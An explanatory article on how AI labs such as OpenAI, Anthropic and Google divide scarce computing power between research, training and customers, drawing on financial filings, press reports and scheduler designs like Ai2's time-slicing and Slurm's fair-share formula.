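# How AI labs decide which teams get computing power and which models get trained

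## Why do AI labs run short of computing power and electricity?

AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that build large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are probably the five with the most hardware. All five have less computing power, which the industry calls compute, than their staff and customers would use, so someone in each lab has to decide what runs now and what waits. Those decisions affect which models the lab builds and when, whether the service stays up for paying customers, and how much the lab learns about the safety of its models.

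AI labs train and run their models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, and training or running it means multiplying and adding those numbers in huge grids. An accelerator can do many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time but can handle a much wider range of tasks. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which cost over $30,000 each according to *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026). Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Because these chips differ in computing power, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's chip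 makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million.

### What the chips are for

Work on a new model begins with small experiments. To test a change to the data or the design, a researcher trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares them. Many such experiments come before a large training run, in which thousands of accelerators train a single model for weeks or months. An Anthropic researcher interviewed for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* said useful results go up to the people who decide on the large runs, who want to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. After the large run, the lab trains the model further to shape its skills and behaviour, a stage called post-training.

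Running the finished model is called inference. Every customer question takes accelerator time, so demand for computing power grows with the number of customers and what they ask for, regardless of the lab's plans. The lab's staff are also heavy users, because they use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to write code and run experiments. Each agent occupies accelerators for as long as it works.

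Safety research uses all of these. Some researchers train altered versions of a model to see how bad behaviour arises, others study its internal workings, and testers put a new model through thousands of trial tasks before release. This work is easy to postpone because a safety study can usually wait a month without anyone outside the lab noticing, while customers need answers within seconds or minutes.

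### What one large run displaces

Suppose a lab has a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, and one team wants 8,000 of them for ten weeks, or about 13.4 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $34 million, but the lab has already committed to paying for the cluster whatever runs on it. The decision therefore depends on the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of those hours.

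The other teams now have 2,000 accelerators between them. If customers' requests take 1,200, 800 remain for experiments. If a typical experiment needs 100 accelerators for three days, the teams can run about 190 experiments between them over the ten weeks, compared with about 2,050 without the big run. A study that needs 1,000 accelerators at once can't start on the remaining 800 unless its researchers redesign it.

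The lab could also take chips back from the big run. If it moves 1,000 of the 8,000 chips to a safety study at the halfway point and leaves them there, the new model arrives five days late, assuming the run slows down in proportion. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on what the lab thinks its competitors are doing and what it expects to learn from the study.

Even Nvidia, which designs the chips, faces this choice, because a customer would have bought every GPU that its researchers keep. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Goldman that his own teams can't get enough GPUs, and that chief executive Jensen Huang tends to answer that "those are sold".

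### Why money does not end the shortage

Even AI labs with plenty of money can run short of computing power. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, yet it had spent that spring asking rivals for chips. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, describes the talks, mostly citing unnamed people familiar with them. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had become so popular that the service kept failing. In late March, co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk at xAI's offices to arrange a rental. In May, Anthropic announced a lease of more than 300 megawatts from Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in a deal worth up to $45 billion. Anthropic's chief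 executive, Dario Amodei, also called Meta's chief AI officer. Meta considered lending chips but decided against it for the time being.

Spending more adds capacity slowly, because a new data centre takes years to build and buyers reserve chips well ahead. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April 2026 that some of the company's own AI chips were largely sold out years in advance. A lab therefore relies this year mostly on computing power it ordered a year or more ago, based on a forecast it made then.

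Forecasts of demand are often badly wrong. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and no sensible planner would have ordered hardware for such rapid growth. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly doubled over the following quarter, from about $3 billion to about $6 billion, which was still slower than its revenue had grown.

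A lab could protect itself against a shortage by ordering far more computing power than it expects to need, but the contracts make this dangerous. A few years ago, a small company could rent a cluster from Amazon without promising to keep it. Cloud providers now ask for contracts of several years, often with as much as 30 percent paid up front, and sometimes for a guarantor who will pay if the customer can't. Evan Conrad, who runs the compute broker San Francisco Compute, compared this in the Hindustan Times story to a landlord who replaces a monthly tenancy with a five-year lease and wants the first year's rent in advance. The large labs commit to far bigger sums. Reuters reported in September, from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and that it would owe about 80 percent of this whether or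 not it used the capacity. Anthropic would owe that money even if its revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, stopped growing.

Start-ups face the same bet with smaller financial reserves. Noah Shinn, chief executive of the AI assistant company Instinct, has talked publicly about whether to buy compute now for 100 million users who may never come. Zach Bratun-Glennon, an investor at Gradient Ventures, said that leasing too much compute can bankrupt a company, while leasing too little stunts its growth and annoys its users. Some companies hedge by reserving more than they need, which leaves less for others, and some have had to resell capacity when the demand they predicted didn't appear.

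A signed contract does not always produce a working data centre. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian lab Cohere, complained that suppliers announce large projects and then cancel them or build much less. The start-up Arcee lost a partner's commitments of both capital and computing capacity when the partner's data centre ran late.

Rising rental prices for AI chips are evidence of the shortage. The hourly cost of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in the year to October 2026, according to the data firm SemiAnalysis. Rent on an old chip like the H100 ought to fall as better ones arrive, because AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The new price affects even the decisions of labs that signed contracts earlier and don't pay it, because it indicates what they could earn by renting their chips to someone else. xAI, for example, rented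 out the entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of a second site to Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for both.

Epoch AI estimates, with a good deal of uncertainty, that the five biggest developers together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, serve other cloud customers, or run smaller companies' models, and much of it is under contract or belongs to owners who want it themselves. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year while the world's total tripled, and Anthropic's has probably grown faster still, so both have been taking a larger share. Their share can't keep rising for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that together start with 20 percent of the total, and whose compute grows a third faster than the world's total, hold about 80 percent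 within five years. After that, their growth depends on how fast the industry can make chips and house them. Continuing to grow fourfold a year would mean more than doubling capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

### Electricity

OpenAI has described its size in gigawatts of data-centre capacity: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Electric power is a sensible measure because the power supply is the hardest part of a data centre to change. Chips are replaced every few years, but the grid connection, transformers and cooling limit how many can run.

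How much computing fits under that ceiling depends on the chips. Dividing OpenAI's power figures by Epoch AI's estimates of its hardware gives roughly 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. At the 2023 rate, the imaginary cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about 20 megawatts. At the 2025 rate, 20 megawatts would support about 18,000. Replacing old chips is therefore one way to get more computing from a site that is already using all its power, though the lab has to buy its computing power again.

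Chips cannot run until the building that houses them has power. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, reported in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery of its hardware and the first income from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its use, which would mean that between 4 and 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Shipping and assembly account for some of that gap, and the estimate does not show how many chips were waiting for electricity.

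Regulators have begun to address the queue for grid connections. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic had promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, bring new generation online and reduce its consumption when demand peaks. A data centre that draws less power at peak hours does less computing then, unless it has its own generators or batteries. Anthropic is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in other companies' buildings.

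OpenAI paused its planned Stargate data centre in the UK in April 2026, citing energy costs. The company was also cutting its spending ahead of a possible share listing, so energy costs may be only part of the reason.

Capacity in one place is also a poor substitute for capacity in another. Accelerators exchange results constantly during a large training run, so they need to be close together and connected by very fast links. Ten sites with 1,000 accelerators each can run models for customers but are close to useless for a training run that needs 8,000. Code tuned for one type of chip also runs badly on another, or doesn't run, until engineers adapt it. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one campus in Indiana, and rented Nvidia chips and Google TPUs elsewhere. Some capacity is tied to a single use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models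 for its own cloud customers on hardware that may add a quarter to OpenAI's total, but OpenAI doesn't control those machines and can't give them to its researchers.

### Why faster coding makes the shortage worse

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides model development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing and interpreting experiments. AI has most visibly sped up the engineering. Claude, Anthropic's model, now writes more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. When a researcher needed a week to program an experiment, programming time limited the number of experiments. Without that delay, the same researcher can have several ready by the evening, and all of them need accelerators.

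A July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, treats progress in AI as dependent on labour and compute. Its author guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research and development as a whole to go twice as fast. This matches a simple formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, 3.5 times the labour yields 3.5^0.55, or about twice the progress.

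*Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article on the site Barlark, attributes these exponents to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An AI model writes the site, and the article condenses a post on the forum LessWrong, so it is a weak source for the attribution, but anyone can check the algebra. Doubling effective labour raises both progress and the value of one more chip-hour by 46 percent. If extra chips cost no more than the earlier ones, a lab that balances the two inputs will also want to double its research compute. In practice extra chips cost more, as the rental market shows, so the lab will stop short of doubling and its researchers will want more compute than they get.

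METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw no evidence that limits on training compute or experiment compute would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. METR had little confidence in this conclusion. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information,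 and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

At least one of the researchers METR interviewed still seems to have been short of compute. Barlark relays that this person was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. Both statements can be true, because METR was asking whether the company would hit a limit. A company that keeps adding compute may not hit one, even while each of its researchers uses up an allotment and asks for more. Anthropic can enlarge the allotment by buying chips, which takes time, or by taking them from training runs and paying customers, which is much faster.

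## What do labs spend their compute on?

Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute between research, training and customers. The best public information comes from labs' efforts to raise money from investors. OpenAI gave investors spending figures in September 2024, journalists saw the documents, and Epoch AI built a breakdown from the press reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a rougher estimate for 2025. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, which Epoch AI also tabulated.

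Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The table uses two readings of that filing: Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University. R&D compute is the compute used to run experiments and train models. The S-1 separately reports only the cost of serving paying customers, so in the rows based on it, the "R&D and other" column also includes use of Claude by free users and staff.

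| Lab | Period | Serving | R&D and other | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about 26% | about 74% | Epoch AI, from press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about 40% | about 60% | Epoch AI, from press reports before the S-1 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | at most 38% | at least 62% | Gan, from the S-1 |
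| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | at most 44% | at least 56% | Tom's Hardware, from the S-1 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 73% | Tom's Hardware, from the S-1 |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | about 21% | about 79% | Epoch AI, from listing documents |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | about 5% | about 95% | Epoch AI, from listing documents |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | | not published | not published | |

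### OpenAI

According to the press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, a cost its accounts "amortized", or spread, over multiple years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion, which brings R&D compute to $5 billion out of $6.8 billion, or about 74 percent. The assumption makes little difference, since R&D's share would be 69 percent with no spreading and 77 percent with three years. The bigger weakness is that the documents date from September and relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

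OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though their share of spending fell to about half. Epoch AI cites a projected R&D compute bill of about $9 billion for 2025, nearly twice the 2024 figure. Media reports put the total cloud bill at $16 billion, which implies that the rest, mostly inference, grew even faster, from $1.8 billion to roughly $7 billion.

### Anthropic's accounts

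Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its cost of revenue, which is what it spent to serve paying customers, was $2.38 billion, so serving them accounted for at most 27 percent of the compute and infrastructure spending. A year earlier, the figures were $2.33 billion and $1.02 billion, or at most 44 percent. These percentages are upper limits because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute.

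That leaves about $6.6 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million of it. The rest, at least $5.93 billion or 66 percent of the total, paid for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models. The accounts don't separate those three, so outsiders can't tell how much went to experiments and how much to staff running Claude to write code.

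Serving customers took a smaller share of compute spending even though revenue rose 14-fold between the two half-years. The cost of serving rose 2.3-fold, while total compute spending rose 3.8-fold. Better efficiency explains part of this, but Anthropic also told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had. Each dollar spent on serving brought in nearly $7 of revenue, which seems a strong reason to give customers more chips. Gan infers that Anthropic values research compute above the revenue the same chips would earn from customers. That inference is reasonable, but $7 is an average, and additional serving may have brought in less per dollar.

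Current sales also depend more on research spending than the accounts suggest. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, points out that models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped developing models, it would presumably lose many of those customers quickly. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of R&D, an arbitrary share, as a cost of serving customers would reduce the revenue left after such costs from about 85 percent to 55.5 percent of the total.

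The split can change a lot within a year. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi. Combined with Gan's ceiling of 38 percent for the year, this figure implies a ceiling of about 35 percent for the second half, compared with 44 percent before it and 27 percent after it.

The share of Anthropic's compute used for serving may well have risen in the third quarter of 2026, since the company had said it would use its new capacity from SpaceX mainly to relax limits on paying customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the increase in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of the year at $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. About $9.8 billion of that fell in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed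 and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue growth slowed in the same quarter and Anthropic returned to an operating loss.

### Other labs

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that also need chips for other businesses, so the parent company divides up its chips before the lab allocates its share. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to outside companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommending content. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total, including the Gemini work in the cloud division. That would be equivalent to about 1.6 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1 million to 2.5 million.

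Outside analysts estimated that Meta split its compute roughly evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has since promised the AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and its share has probably grown. Epoch AI estimates the lab's compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a wide range. The figure for xAI, about 615,000, is firmer because most of the chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. None of these estimates separates the compute each lab uses for research from the compute it uses to serve customers.

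MiniMax and Z.ai have more detailed accounts but are tiny by comparison. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai had $27 million in the first half. A high R&D share is expected with so little revenue. The numbers are also less precise than the audited-looking documents behind them suggest. Epoch AI gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for three quarters on one page and $141 million for four quarters on another, and Z.ai's figure leaves out hardware the company owns.

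### Why the shares are hard to compare

All these shares measure spending, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing under different contracts. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity, and says this usually costs more per unit. Suppose a lab uses 100 chip-hours for research at $2 each and 100 to serve customers at $4 each. Serving customers takes half of the chip-hours but accounts for two thirds of the bill.

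OpenAI's inference figure appears to include its many free users, while Anthropic's 27 percent covers only paying customers. Adding Tom's Hardware's estimate for free access raises the upper bound on Anthropic's inference share to about 34 percent. That is a fairer comparison with OpenAI's half, though the two figures come from different years.

The line between training and inference is blurred. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model answers many practice questions, a grader scores the answers, and the training process adjusts the model to favour answers like those that scored well. Producing the answers is inference, but the compute counts as R&D. When asked about the split, Peter Hoeschele, who runs the data centre team for OpenAI's Stargate project, said "Let's stop talking about training versus inference", according to The Information. He said that models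 are now ideally running and training all the time.

### One pool of chips

In the S-1, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it divides between customers, its own staff's use of Claude, research and building new models. It plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload" (S-1, quoted in Gan). The 27 percent therefore shows where the money went, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic set a target. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Even its estimate of how much research compute went to safety relies on best-effort labels for one week.

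If a lab keeps all its chips in a single pool, a chip that runs an experiment today could serve customers tomorrow, so each research team competes with paying customers as well as with the other teams. Anthropic has built its own software to spread work across four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

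The pool is less interchangeable than the description suggests. Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, it could be left with leased infrastructure that is poorly suited to the new ones. The Colossus 1 data centre, which it rents from SpaceX, may be an example. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok* suggests that Musk leased it out partly because its mix of GPU types was a poor fit for a large training run. Meanwhile, xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, according to a passage from SpaceX's S-1 that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. Chips like those at Colossus 1 can relieve a shortage for customers, but they help a team that wants to train a large model only if other work moves to them and frees better-suited chips.

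### Experiments and final training runs

The final training runs that produce a lab's released models use less than half of its R&D compute. Epoch AI estimated the cost of these runs for OpenAI's models from early 2024 to early 2025. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive, with estimated ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have used about 187 million chip-hours and cost about $374 million.

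For most other models there is better evidence about the number of calculations than about the cluster. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out how to turn that number into a cost:

cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 calculations. A run of 2 × 10^25 calculations, on chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 calculations per second, would need about 22 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves). At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $45 million, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute bill for 2024. All the final training runs together cost roughly $500 million, or 9.6 percent of that bill.

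Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at the two Chinese labs, where the share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12 percent. Three companies are a small sample, but the pattern isn't limited to very rich labs, since OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on R&D compute as either of the others.

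The other 80 to 90 percent pays for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, and models that the lab never releases, some of which may have needed large training runs too. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix the code, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

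This matters for disputes because the compute used for experiments can mostly be divided. A manager can cut a team from 500 chips to 400, leaving it to run fewer experiments or wait longer for results, and can reverse the decision the next week. A new request for 200 chips, whether for a safety study or a better way to filter data, competes with many others of about the same size, any of which could be cut slightly.

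The largest runs leave much less room for compromise. They need tens of thousands of closely connected chips for months, so the lab has to decide whether to do the run at all. One run can also take up far more of a lab's capacity than its share of annual spending suggests. Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run probably lasted from May to September 2024. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, which suggests around 200,000 in the middle of 2024 if the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate. On those numbers, the GPT-4.5 run occupied between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips while it lasted, but cost about 7 percent of the year's R&D compute budget.

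## Who decides which team gets compute, and how?

A lab's leaders must approve a run as large as GPT-4.5, but they can't review every small experiment. Senior managers therefore set how much compute each part of the company gets, the managers below them divide it among projects, and software picks which job starts next when chips become available.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described how the company allocates computing power in a 2025 podcast interview. Top management (at the time, chief executive Sam Altman and applications head Fidji Simo) splits capacity between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share. Below them, a small operations team moves accelerators from projects that are ending to ones that are starting. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering" because people keep pitching good ideas and there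 aren't enough chips for all of them.

OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). A researcher whose small test succeeds in the second week of a quarter would otherwise have to wait eleven weeks for the chips to repeat it at a larger scale, so OpenAI also grants "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects between budget meetings. Kahn's sources knew the process from the Superalignment team, a safety group whose flex requests OpenAI routinely refused, and other teams may have fared differently. The sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

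OpenAI researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" in early 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a story from the Financial Times. One person familiar with OpenAI's research plans said that life outside the central teams had become "increasingly political". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this description, saying that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute and included "hundreds of bottom-up projects".

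If there are hundreds of projects, no executive can know them all well. Reviewing 300 projects for 15 minutes each would take 75 hours every quarter. Executives presumably rely on summaries from managers, each of whom wants compute for their own team.

Some of these people have changed roles since Brockman's interview. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Simo moved to a part-time advisory role in July 2026 because of illness. Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026). Jakub Pachocki was still chief scientist in September, when *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered his call for labs to be ready to slow down.

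In October, OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju, who used to run infrastructure at xAI, in charge of its compute and data centre units, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026). India TV reported in *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026) that Ruddarraju answers directly to Brockman. Brockman therefore oversees both the unit that supplies the chips and the product business, which competes with research for them. It isn't clear from outside whether this has shifted compute from research towards products.

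### Google

Google Brain, one of Google's two former AI labs, allocated compute through something like a market. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price of a chip rose and fell with demand. Two former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described the system to Bloomberg, whose story ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*.

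The story gives no prices, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 researchers each get 100 credits a week and share 1,000 chips. If everyone spends all their credits, the price of using one chip for a week settles at 10 credits, and each researcher gets 10 chips. If half of them spend nothing that week, the price falls to 5 credits and the others get 20 chips each. Nobody has to compare the projects, because each researcher decides whether an experiment is worth this week's price or can wait for a cheaper week.

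An experiment that needs 100 chips at once would take 1,000 credits at the full price, or ten people's allowance. Some Brain researchers therefore pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Goldie remembered pooling as a powerful way for a group to bond and make something happen.

In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, a London lab with a more top-down structure, to catch up with OpenAI and other rivals. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai said it is tight whenever the company is training a large model. Researchers who want more have to persuade their managers. Goldie, who left to found the start-up Ricursive Intelligence, said she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me" for permission.

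Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its top priorities, and that it balances the needs of current customers and users against long-term research. Sundar Pichai, the CEO of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said that leaders make sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models, because everything else at the company depends on them. Neither Google nor Pichai explained in these statements who ranks the projects or how a team can appeal.

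The formal process isn't always final. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it and moves compute to projects he thinks are important, according to unnamed people cited by Hindustan Times. Brin can do this whatever his formal role, because he and his co-founder Larry Page together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. This can rescue a good project that the process missed, but it also makes every other allocation less certain and gives researchers a reason to lobby him.

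### How a scheduler shares out the chips

Once managers have set the budgets, a program called a scheduler determines which jobs run on which chips. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives an unusually frank account of how this can go wrong. About 150 researchers at the nonprofit lab share thousands of Nvidia GPUs, grouped in clusters of 88 to 1,024. At any moment, the researchers are requesting two to three times as many GPUs as Ai2 has.

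Under the old system, researchers gave each job a priority level. They could also protect it from preemption, where the scheduler stops a running job to make room for another. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could hold at once, but not on how long they could hold them.

This arrangement encouraged waste. Debugging jobs often waited so long that researchers ran jobs that did nothing, just to hold GPUs for when a problem came up. There was no penalty for marking a job as high priority, so eventually every job that ran was high priority, and lower-priority jobs got no GPU time. Engineers had to negotiate with the owners of protected jobs before shutting down a faulty machine, and these negotiations came to take up most of the time on-call engineers spent answering support tickets.

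Ai2 tried controlling the priority levels more strictly and then gave important projects their own GPUs. Those GPUs sat idle whenever those projects had no experiment ready, while other teams waited.

Much larger companies have had the same trouble. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, found idle GPUs alongside high demand at Alibaba, because users reserved far more than they used. When Alibaba let low-priority jobs run on the spare GPUs, with the scheduler able to stop them at any time, the share of GPUs assigned to jobs rose from 68 to 93 percent. The video-generation company Runway also guarantees teams a quota but lends out whatever they aren't using, and stops the borrower's job when the owner wants the GPUs back. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026), in *No Idle GPUs*, report that this raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points.

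Ai2 began to allocate GPU time instead of GPUs. Managers can't predict when a team will need its chips, because that depends on the results of future experiments, but they can decide in advance how important each line of research is. So each manager now divides a share of GPU time between the projects they oversee. In Ai2's example, a programme with 70 percent of a cluster gives half of that to one project, which is then entitled to 35 percent of the whole. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, that is about 258,000 GPU-hours over 30 days. The project could use about 358 GPUs throughout or, in principle, twice as many for half the month.

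The scheduler uses these budgets when it ranks queued jobs. It also guarantees each job a minimum running time, which it deducts from the team's budget, and can stop the job once that time is up. Ai2 calls this time-slicing. A stopped training job can resume from its last save if it saves its progress regularly. A researcher can still occupy a GPU with a job that does nothing, but this now uses up hours that the team could have used for experiments.

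PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's account, gives the results of a 30-day trial:

| Measure | Before | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Promised GPU time that teams received | not given | 98% overall, 90% for the worst-served of 15 allocations |
| GPUs occupied by jobs | 98% | 98% |
| Time within which 90% of debugging jobs started | 2 hours | 30 seconds |
| Machine repairs that needed a person to step in | | down 74% |

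Repairs fell because jobs on a faulty machine now leave it automatically when their guaranteed time runs out. But interactive sessions, in which a researcher works directly on a GPU, are less convenient than before because they are now protected for at most eight hours. Large jobs can also wait longer because free GPUs are scattered across the cluster, a problem Ai2 is still investigating.

The change in debugging times is so large that it's unlikely to be due to chance, even though the trial had no control group. The occupancy figures are less informative because a job that does nothing still counts as occupying its GPU, so the old 98 percent included some waste. None of the figures shows whether Ai2's research got better. The new scheduler would deliver GPU hours just as reliably if managers gave too many to the wrong project.

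### The fair-share formula

Ai2 points out that its scheduling algorithms are old, and that the new part is the budgets that managers feed into them. Fair-share scheduling is one of these older methods. It lowers a team's priority as the team uses more than its assigned share. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* sets out a standard version for Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use:

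priority = 2^(−U/S)

Here S is the fraction of the cluster that managers have assigned to a team, and U is the fraction of recent use that the team accounts for. A team that has used nothing has a priority of 1, and a team that has used exactly its share has a priority of 0.5. For three teams that between them account for all recent use, the formula gives:

| Team | Assigned share (S) | Fraction used (U) | U/S | Priority |
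|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.25 |

If all three teams submit similar jobs now, A's goes first, even though A and B have used the same amount of the cluster. C's goes last because C has used twice its share. C can still run jobs, since the formula only orders the queue, and a team at the back gets any chips that would otherwise be idle.

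Slurm gives recent use more weight than old use, halving the weight of past use every seven days by default. If C submits nothing for a week while the cluster stays full, its U falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and its priority returns to 0.50. A big run lowers a team's priority only briefly if this half-life is short, but for months if it is long.

A team might try to get around its share by having a colleague who has used little compute submit its jobs. Slurm's older method for setting priority prevents this by counting part of each user's usage against their colleagues. In one of SchedMD's examples, two people have equal rights to an account with 10 percent of the machine. One has used 25 percent of the machine, and the other has a priority of only 0.125 despite never having run a job. This protects other teams but seems harsh on the colleague. Since 2019 Slurm has used a newer method, Fair Tree,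 by default, though administrators can switch back to the older one.

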